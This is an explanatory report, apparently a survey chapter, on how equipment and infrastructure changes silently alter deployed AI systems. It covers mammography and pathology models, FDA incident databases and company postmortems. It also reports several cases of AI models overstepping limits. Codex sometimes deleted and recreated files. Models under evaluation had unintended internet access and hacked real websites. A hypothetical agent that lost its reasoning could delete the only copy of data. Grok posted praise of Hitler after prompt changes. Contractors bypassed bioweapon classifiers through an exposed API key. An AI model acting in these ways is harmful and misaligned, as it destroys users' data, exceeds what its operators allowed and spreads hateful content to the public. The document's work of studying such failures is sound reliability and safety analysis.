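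Smaller changes in prevalence do less damage. If the share of women with cancer doubled from 1% to 2%, alignment would lower the share of cancers caught by less than one percentage point. Assuming stable prevalence is therefore fairly safe in routine screening, where cancer is rare, but much less safe in a hospital department whose mix of patients can change quickly.

Alignment could also conceal that a model has become less accurate. On the Philips device in Switzerland, it would have raised the scores and brought the number of flagged women back to normal. It would not have changed the order of the scores, so the software would still have ranked too many cancers below healthy breasts. A clinic that aligns its scores can no longer use the recall rate as a warning sign, so it has to keep monitoring the original scores.

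Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that staff can look for other explanations, such as a change in patients' ages. They also point out that regulators control changes to approved medical devices, so a program that alters its own output without supervision may need their prior approval.

### The same tissue on different scanners

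In mammography, researchers can't easily separate the effects of the machine from differences between patients, because each extra image exposes a woman to more radiation. Pathology avoids this problem because a laboratory can scan the same thin slice of tissue, mounted on a glass slide, as many times as needed.

For *SCORPION* (2025), researchers at Lunit, a medical AI company in South Korea, scanned 480 tissue samples on five scanners each and aligned the resulting 2,400 images so that each set of five shows exactly the same tissue. If a model gives different answers within a set, differences between patients cannot be the reason. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether a model remained accurate on a scanner not used in its training. That is a weaker test, because a model can have the same average accuracy on two scanners while making mistakes on different patients.

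Larger models have not solved the problem. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), also from Lunit, tested foundation models, which are trained on large collections of slides so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. Their outputs still varied with the scanner, although they were expected to cope better with unfamiliar equipment. The paper proposes an extra training step that rewards a model for treating images from different scanners alike. This made the models more consistent without lowering their accuracy at predicting a mutation in EGFR, a gene that can affect the choice of cancer drug. Because the step changes the model's weights, a hospital that has bought a finished product would have to wait for its supplier to apply it.

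Roschewitz and colleagues also tested the alignment method on pathology slides from hospitals that stain tissue differently. The method restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity at two new hospitals, while Youden's index stayed at about 0.86. The test was favorable because exactly half of the images from every hospital contained cancer, which made the method's assumption about prevalence true by design.

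### Reports to the US regulator

The studies so far show that equipment changes can alter a model's results, but not how often this happens in hospitals. One place to look is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that manufacturers must report such events, while doctors and patients can do so voluntarily.

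The review *From model failure to system harm* describes 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% involved actual harm. The data going into the device was the problem in 82% of the reports and an error by the algorithm in 9%, which at first sight suggests that input faults are far more common than algorithm faults.

The 82% figure is misleading evidence about silent failures. Of those 218 reports, 203 described machines that failed to capture any data, for example because a scanner would not turn on, stopped halfway or moved its arm unexpectedly. Staff notice such faults immediately. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports. Only 15 reports described images or signals that reached the algorithm with errors in them, compared with 25 about the algorithm itself. An upgrade that makes images sharper would belong with those 15, but it might not be reported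 at all.

Many reports don't contain enough information to identify the cause. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. It classed 25.2% as possibly related to the AI and found another 34.5% had too little detail to tell. The official problem codes don't help much either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses 27 main categories, one of which covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, so a count of reports in that category can't distinguish a model's error from a bug in the surrounding software.

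Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, more than 98% of which concerned fewer than five devices. The event's date was missing from 32% of the reports and its location from all of them. An investigator would need both to connect a fault with an equipment upgrade. Neither of the two deaths reported had a known connection with the device. In one injury report, a test of blood flow to the heart had wrongly come back normal, and the manufacturer traced this to a human analyst's mistake.

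The number of reports is also a poor measure of risk, because the database does not record how often hospitals use each device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reported events for 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 may have been safe, rarely used or used by people who did not report problems.

The system's most serious limitation is that it collects reports about individual events, and better forms would not fix this. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, so the fault is visible only across the whole group. The Scottish update would have been just as hard to report. Each healthy woman Mia flagged for recall would have looked like an ordinary false alarm, the mammography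 machine was working as its maker intended, and Mia had not changed. The near absence of such cases from the database is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare.

### What happens in a working clinic

Unlike laboratory tests, records from real clinics show how large the effects of actual changes are, and they include faults that nobody would have thought to test. Roschewitz and colleagues had to choose how much to sharpen their images, whereas the change in Scotland was one that Hologic's engineers had actually released.

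The Scottish service later used Mia on current patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial, which ran from February to October 2023. Two people read each mammogram as usual. If Mia flagged a woman whom they had not recalled, senior readers looked at her images again. They did so for 1,345 women, recalled 55 of them and found 11 additional cancers.

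Because of the earlier findings, the service made no hardware or software changes to its mammography machines during the trial. This was a sensible precaution for a seven-month study, but a hospital cannot put off updates forever. The machines had also already been updated to software version 1.10 before the trial began. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia first, but the team lacked the time and approvals, so it used thresholds based on the older images. Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that chance or the newer machine software might explain the increase, but the trial also used a newer version of Mia, so it is impossible to be sure.

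A much simpler fault had a larger effect. An error in an old computer system ended a mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, never reached Mia. These women still received normal screening from two human readers. But Mia had helped to find about one additional cancer per 1,000 women, so the fault may have caused the trial to miss four or five cancers. This rough estimate allows for images that Mia would have excluded anyway, and is based on only 11 cancers. No test of Mia's accuracy could have revealed the problem, because Mia worked normally on every image it received.

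Kelly and colleagues had a similar experience when they connected Google's system to two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24. The system ran in the background and did not affect anyone's care. The team had set its thresholds using images from about 2016, aiming for a recall rate at most two percentage points above the first human reader's. After two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human readers. It still told cancers from healthy breasts as well as it had in the earlier tests.

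After the team raised the thresholds, the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, the second still more than five points above the human reader's 4.7%. Kelly and colleagues attribute part of the original mismatch to newer machines. But human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of patients varied between periods, so no one can tell from the data how much each change contributed. Recall rates also varied so much from week to week that a smaller shift would have been hard to spot.

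## Incident reports: faults that lowered the quality of answers

A company that serves a language model rarely learns which of the model's answers were wrong. Complaints are often the first sign of a fault, but they are hard to interpret because some users are always unhappy. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI investigated waves of complaints and published what they found. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, also explained an outage that began with a machine-learning model's input file. Nearly all of the causes described in these reports were outside the models' weights.

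### Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three. Some users began to complain of worse answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these from the usual complaints. By late August, the complaints had become frequent enough for the company to investigate. It found three separate faults, which McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail.

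| Fault | Models affected | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, when the fix began to roll out | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 | Not published |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
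| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 | Not published |
| Compiler fault | Opus 3 (probably) | Until September 12 | Not published |

The longest fault began when Anthropic's router started sending some short requests to servers configured for long ones. These servers were for an upcoming version with a context window (the maximum amount of text a model can process at once) of a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent them many more short requests, and the worst hour came two days later. The postmortem does not explain why the servers gave worse answers to short requests.

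About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Some fared much worse because the routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. If the router had picked 0.8% of requests at random, someone who sent 100 would have had a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server, usually once or twice. With sticky routing, fewer people would notice a problem, but a few would get bad answers repeatedly.

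Customers who reached Claude through other companies saw much less of the problem, so two people using the same model could truthfully give opposite reports about it. The fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock at its peak, and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults didn't affect those platforms.

An average score can hide a routing fault. Suppose accuracy was 80% on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by 0.08 percentage points, and it would take roughly a million test questions to distinguish that drop from chance. Even in the worst hour, accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points, while the score on a 1,000-question test typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance. A test that bypassed the router would not detect the fault, however many questions it used.

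The corrupted output was easier to notice. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to its TPU servers, and a speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and now checks for unexpected characters before each release.

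### How a repair exposed a compiler fault

The remaining fault arose in the step that picks each token. For Claude, the server normally picks from only the most likely tokens, which together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability, so it first has to find them. Sorting the whole vocabulary is slow, especially when the scores are spread over dozens of chips. Finding only the k highest scores is faster, and finding them approximately is faster still.

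*A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* describes a method that Chern and colleagues proposed in 2022. It divides the scores into equal groups, keeps the highest score from each group, sorts those winners and returns the top k. Suppose that k is 3 and there are twelve scores in four groups:

- Group 1: 9, 8, 1
- Group 2: 7, 3, 2
- Group 3: 5, 4, 0
- Group 4: 6, 2, 1

The true top three are 9, 8 and 7. The method keeps 9, 7, 5 and 6 as the group winners and returns 9, 7 and 6. It loses the 8 because the 9 was in the same group. The paper also covers keeping the best two from each group, which would recover the 8 but leave eight scores to sort instead of four. Both versions always keep the highest score, because no score in its group is higher.

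Anthropic used approximate top-k because it was much faster and should have made mistakes only among unlikely tokens. But a bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could drop even the most likely token. If "Paris" has a 97% chance of being the next word but is dropped, the sampler picks from the words that shared the other 3%.

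An earlier workaround had hidden this bug for months. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token even at a temperature of zero. Engineers later traced this to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time, so two operations could identify different tokens as the most likely. In a simplified example, one step records the top score as 8.03, but the next step looks for that score in a list where it has been rounded to 8.0, so it finds no match and the token is lost.

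In August 2025, engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary, and this exposed the bug in approximate top-k. The repair was sensible, but nobody knew that the workaround had also been masking that bug. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which correcting a badly calibrated signal makes a model worse.

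The bug was very hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and then work perfectly. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and found that users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Engineers also found that an exact search had become fast enough to use, so they switched to it.

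Mike Hearn, whose comment appears in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code. He pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug printed its output without checking it. Such a check would have been simple to write, because a correct approximation always includes the highest score. It might still have missed the bug, though, because the bug depended on the surrounding operations and a unit test usually runs code in isolation.

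Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some outputs by hand and tried the change on a small group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not affect the final score. A small trial group may also have too little traffic to produce the batch sizes that trigger a fault, though the postmortem doesn't say whether this happened.

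Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic explains, in a passage Willison quotes, that its engineers have limited access to conversations users haven't submitted as feedback, so they couldn't examine many of the bad answers. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which had looked routine.

### OpenAI, October 2025

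OpenAI received many similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, after it launched the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025. Its employees had not noticed a problem, and its main product statistics did not show one. OpenAI assigned a team to spend a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one, and published the results in Tibo's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025).

The team tested the model on each type of hardware in use and found slightly worse performance on some older machines. It also trained statistical models to predict whether users kept using Codex, based on details such as hardware, software version and time of day. The results gave some support to the finding about older machines, and OpenAI then removed those machines. The report does not explain how they lowered performance or give the share of requests they had handled.

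When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex asks the model to summarize it, clears the history and continues from the summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance falls as the number of compactions in a session rises, partly because later summaries could be summaries of earlier ones. If each summary kept 90% of the important details, for example, 73% would remain after three compactions and 59% after five.

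A growing share of sessions used compaction, so average quality could fall without any new fault as more conversations ran into an existing weakness. A test of short tasks would not have found this, because short tasks never trigger compaction.

The team also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens the sampler may choose so that the output has a required form. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes responded by switching languages mid-sentence. In OpenAI's example, an English answer about a computer program continues in Korean. OpenAI believes the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions but doesn't say when it began. The symptom is almost the same as the stray Thai characters in Claude's answers, but the two companies give different causes, so an engineer could not identify the cause from the symptom alone.

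The team compared the exact tokens that reached the model under versions of OpenAI's programming interface spanning several months, and found that the prompt's description of the available tools had gained two newline characters. After further analysis, the team concluded that this had no effect on performance. By contrast, Pape and colleagues found that one extra marker lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on math problems by 8.3 points. An engineer who finds such a difference has to test it, because its size is a poor predictor of its effect.

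The team also ruled out several other possible causes, including two months of prompt changes and the web search feature. They noticed that when an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again. If something interrupted the agent between those steps, the file could be lost. OpenAI planned to train future models not to do this, so the problem was at least partly in the weights.

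OpenAI concluded that the complaints came from a combination of smaller problems and changes in how people used Codex, such as connecting more tools, rather than from a single large fault. This is plausible, and the team investigated much more thoroughly than a company usually would. But the conclusion depends on the tests being sensitive enough to detect a large fault, and Anthropic's ordinary tests had missed one that reached 16% of requests for an hour.

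### Anthropic, March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints Anthropic received, about Claude Code and two related products, came from problems in the harness. The company explained them on April 23, 2026, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers who called the same models directly through the programming interface were unaffected, so testing the models alone would not have revealed the problem.

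On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. This setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic made the change deliberately and announced it inside the product. Its tests had shown that, on most tasks, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much faster answers. Users could restore the old setting, but most kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. It had known about the loss in quality from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind.

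A more serious fault started on March 26. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that later responses can draw on the reasons for past file edits and tool calls. It also caches the processed conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long break the cache is gone, and the whole conversation has to be processed again. To save users time and money, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning when someone returned after more than an hour.

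The code should have deleted old reasoning once, but it deleted all but the latest block on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent could lose its reasoning about the current task too. It kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

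This fault is the closest to a safety problem in these reports, because an agent's reason for leaving something alone may exist only in its earlier reasoning. For example, an agent might work out that a folder holds the only copy of some data, lose that conclusion, and then delete the folder while tidying the disk. Anthropic reports forgetfulness and poor choices but no accidents of this kind, though the fault could cause them.

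The fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which short tests rarely include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other, a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10. When it later gave the faulty code and related code to two of its models for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

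The last change was a two-sentence instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16 because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

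Anthropic doesn't say how many tests it ran or how large they were, and a company that runs enough tests will see a score drop on one of them by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models did worse on the same test. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7's long-windedness helps it with hard problems, which suggests a plausible mechanism for the drop.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) points out that the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the product and which parts they used. Only the first two changes overlapped, from March 26 to April 7, but to people outside Anthropic all three looked like one long, erratic decline. Anthropic did not publish what share of sessions each change affected.

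### Cloudflare, November 2025

Machine-learning models other than language models are also at risk. Cloudflare uses one to score whether each request to a website seems to come from a person or a bot, and website owners can block requests that look automated. The model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request used for scoring. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it across its network so that the model can keep up with new bots.

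At 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file (Cloudflare, 2025). The program that built the file queried every column in a table by name, without specifying the database. Before the change, the query returned columns from only one such table. Afterward, it also returned columns from the underlying copies, so the file listed features more than once.

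The software that loaded the file had room for 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. The enlarged file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite explain this, because doubling 60 features gives only about 120.

Cloudflare was running two versions of the software that passes requests to websites, and the same bad file made them fail in different ways. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version reported no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. In a smaller failure that was also silent, Cloudflare's email service temporarily lost one of its data sources and became less accurate at detecting spam.

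Customers' traffic began to show errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected this obvious failure three minutes later. Diagnosis took much longer. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so for a while some of the files were good and others bad, depending on which part of the database had produced them. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the staff suspect an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, hosted by another company, also went down. Engineers stopped distributing the bad file at 14:24, and all services were working by 17:06.

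Gradual updates normally limit the damage from a bad change. Here, Cloudflare made the permission change gradually, but the file it affected reached the whole network within minutes. Nothing in the process checked the file properly, because Cloudflare had trusted its own files more than files from customers.

### How often is the model to blame?

These incidents can't show how common such faults are, because companies choose which ones to explain. Google has a longer record. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience with large machine-learning systems to study outages in one of Google's oldest and largest. They concluded that most were not primarily about machine learning.

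Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, attributes 60 of the 96 failures to causes outside machine learning. Typical causes included errors by a scheduling program and data that another program had combined incorrectly. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, classifies 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems" (systems that run on many connected computers), which leaves 30% in neither group. In both summaries, machine learning accounted for a minority of the failures, but the exact share depends on how the causes are classified.

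Failures unrelated to machine learning could still affect which weights a model used. Google's system trained its models continuously, so a scheduling mistake could leave users with an outdated or badly trained model. The study also counted outages, which people notice, and probably missed many faults that only made predictions worse. It supports the idea that ordinary software often breaks AI systems, but it doesn't show how often an infrastructure change alters the behavior of an otherwise unchanged model.

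Huyen expected the share of ordinary software failures to fall as companies developed better tools. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest that such failures remain important, though they are too few and too selective a sample to test the prediction. Huyen also warns that internal errors, such as filling in missing values incorrectly or loading the wrong version of a model, cause many apparent changes in users' data, and a team that attributes such a change to its users may never look for the bug.

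Underwood (2021) observed in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to detect a problem. By 2025, Underwood was head of reliability at Anthropic, where users were the first to detect a problem. Anthropic thanked them in its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs.

### Reading a company's own account

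A company's report is good evidence about how a fault worked. Engineers can see logs and code that outsiders can't, and a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing bug. Outsiders can also check some details. For example, Anthropic published code that reproduces the fault in approximate top-k, which anyone with the same chips and compiler could run.

The same reports are weaker evidence that a company has found every fault. On September 9, 2025, Anthropic reported two separate bugs on its status page and listed both as resolved. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3, and in its final postmortem it described three bugs. Anthropic had said in the earlier notice that the routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, which was accurate for most days but not for the hour when the share reached 16%.

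Users noticed such gaps. After the 2026 report, Fortune (2026) quoted one who appreciated the explanation but didn't trust that Anthropic had found all the problems. Others felt that the company had dismissed their complaints for weeks, and a senior AI executive at AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". These complaints don't establish that another fault existed.

The reports also cannot show how much of the dissatisfaction each fault caused. The 16% figure is the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, and some of those surely received good answers. Apart from the 3% drop on one test, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a number for how much worse the answers became.

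Statements about motives are even harder to check. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never lowers model quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet it had deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort to make answers faster. This is consistent with the statements if "models" means the weights and the service that runs them, though a customer who received a hastier answer might find that definition self-serving.

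Independent reporting often adds little because journalists have to rely on the company's own account. Krebs on Security (2025), for example, quoted Cloudflare's explanation of its outage. Although anyone could see that websites were down, only Cloudflare could trace the failure to a database permission.

Full explanations are also much rarer than incidents. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI posted a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which listed three affected parts of its API. The initial notice gave no cause, and "degraded performance" could mean slow responses or errors as well as worse answers. Someone counting infrastructure faults from status pages would have to guess whether this one had affected the quality of answers.

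The reports on Claude and Codex do not include how often the models refused dangerous requests before, during and after each fault, although these rates matter for alignment. Anthropic's usual checks in 2025 included safety evaluations, but its postmortem gives no results from them. A corrupted token or a lost block of reasoning might have changed some refusals, but the published evidence does not show whether either did.

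## Incident reports: harmful conduct and missing safeguards

Some disclosed incidents involved harmful conduct or missing safeguards. In 2025, changes to the instructions given to Grok, xAI's chatbot, made it post extremist and conspiratorial material in public. At Anthropic, tens of thousands of outside contractors used Claude for eleven months without the classifiers that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. Neither company traced its problem to a change in the model's weights.

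### Grok, July 2025

Users of the social network X can call up Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, and it replies in public. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it sometimes produced such replies without any prompting. xAI explained the incident in a statement that *groks instructies* reproduces. The main events, in Pacific time, were:

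- July 7, about 11 p.m.: An update to code "upstream" of the bot starts adding old instructions to its prompt.
- July 8, morning: xAI notices the replies and begins to investigate.
- July 8, about 3:13 p.m.: xAI turns the bot off on X, 16 hours after the update.
- July 9: Elon Musk, who runs xAI, writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".
- July 11: xAI apologizes and reports that it has removed the old code.

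The update added eleven instructions. xAI looked for the harmful ones by ablation, removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behavior stopped, and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". The lines about tone and engagement came under the heading "Formatting", next to rules about links and languages, so a reviewer could easily have taken them for harmless style advice.

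Ablation can mislead when instructions interact. If either of two lines is enough to cause the behavior, removing only one changes nothing. If the behavior requires both lines, removing either one stops it, so both appear equally responsible. xAI ran several ablations and other experiments but published no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much each line mattered.

xAI said the three lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values and to follow the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. Grok's replies also became part of the thread, so one bad reply may have made the next more likely. The effects outlasted the faulty code. When people asked the newer Grok 4 model for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI post that Willison (2025) quotes. xAI responded by changing the prompts again.

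### Did the weights play a part?

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". There is good evidence for a narrow version of this claim. No other service that used a Grok model was affected, according to xAI, and its tests confirmed that the problem was gone once it had deleted the instructions. The update therefore seems to have triggered the behavior.

The weights also contributed. None of the eleven instructions mentioned Hitler or Jews. The code supplied a request to be engaging and match the tone of a thread, and a model with these weights responded by praising Hitler. A differently trained model might have answered a hostile post with blunt or sarcastic remarks without the antisemitism.

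The best way to tell whether Grok's weights or its instructions were more at fault would be to give other models the same instructions and threads, much as Dubiński and colleagues tried one system prompt on several versions of GPT-4.1. Much of the fault would lie in Grok's weights if most models declined to join in, and most of it would lie in the instructions if most models produced similar posts. xAI's statement includes no such comparison.

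Other details also suggest that the model itself contributed. Musk said Grok was too compliant, a trait that depends at least partly on training. The unprompted replies are hard to explain as echoes of users' posts, though the line about causing offense might account for some of them. Musk had also announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier, and xAI did not address in its statement whether that update contributed.

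In the same month, xAI did accept that another fault involved the weights. Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI adjusted the prompts but also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

The July incident is closer to an alignment failure than a garbled chat template is. Grok remained fluent, and xAI did not report that any protective rule had dropped out of the prompt. An instruction to match someone's tone doesn't plausibly authorize praise for Hitler, and a model with robust values would probably have recognized this. That weakens the objection that Grok was obeying its operator, whose added lines encouraged it to offend people. The system clearly did not do what xAI intended. The model's dispositions were likely also at fault, but this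 is unproven.

xAI already had a suitable kind of test. It evaluates each new model on its own, then connects it to the bot and tests the whole system, including the bot's prompt, against the range of personas found on X. However, the procedure it describes begins with a new model, and on July 7 there wasn't one. The statement does not explain whether xAI skipped these tests for the code update or ran them and missed the problem. Afterward, it replayed the posts and threads that had set Grok off, and added new checks before release.

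### The unauthorized prompt change of May 2025

Grok had a similar problem two months earlier. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt early that morning without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

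The weights contributed less to the May incident than to the July one, because in May a person had told the model what position to take, while in July nobody had asked for antisemitism. The May incident was also partly a failure of internal security, since someone with access had acted deliberately, whereas xAI described the July change as unintended.

The promises xAI made in May might not have prevented the July incident. Reviewing edits to a prompt file works only if that file contains the whole prompt, and in July other code added instructions. In May, and again after the July incident, xAI promised to publish the bot's prompt, but readers of a published prompt cannot see what the software might add to it later.

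### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic uses safeguard classifiers to block dangerous requests about biology in real time. It lets some users work without these restrictions, but in this incident an exemption covered far more people than it should have.

To improve its models, Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers converse with Claude and rate its answers. All traffic from these human-feedback platforms carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag turned off the safety classifiers' blocking and the logging of anything they would have flagged. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the problem that August in its *Risk Report* (2026).

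About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Vendors had vetted the workers, but Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It also thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to provoke harmful answers.

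The classifiers had been off on the human-feedback platforms since the safeguards were introduced, so a month-to-month comparison of those platforms' behavior would have had no change to detect. Anthropic's mistake was to leave the platforms out of its risk assessment. In the notation used earlier, customers and contractors had the same model M but different versions of D, and the assessment covered only the version with classifiers.

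The model's training to refuse dangerous requests may have given some protection. But in the earlier hypothetical, removing the classifier would raise the share of dangerous requests that get harmful answers from 1% to 10%, even though the model would behave as before.

### What the later review could find

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent through the platforms during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

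| Source of the transcripts | Number flagged |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Other contractor work | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

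This is reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about a malicious red-teamer. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have had a 66% chance of missing all five. Even a reader who saw one might not have recognized it, because asking for dangerous information was part of the job. The review also depended on Sonnet 5, which could have missed harmful conversations that nobody then read.

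Anthropic's argument about short conversations rests on the view that someone building a biological weapon would need sustained help over weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) partly disagrees in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, because a single conversation might be enough for an attacker who lacked only one crucial piece of knowledge. Mowshowitz still finds Anthropic's low overall rating of biological risk reasonable for now.

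The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. The company is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a similar gap occurred under that policy, a review after eleven months could cover only about the last tenth of the affected traffic.

In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few vendor workers had exploited a security flaw to get an API key and used it to run models their jobs did not call for. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported no theft of weights or customer data.

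### A corrected risk rating

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off on the human-feedback platforms. It rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as very low. In an August report, Anthropic revised the February rating to low because the assessment had not considered the platforms. It also raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low because of uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests.

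Anthropic also warned of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This warning matters more than the one-step change in the rating because it applies to parts of the system that nobody has thought to check. Mowshowitz points to a comparable failure in which models under evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. By this account, Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

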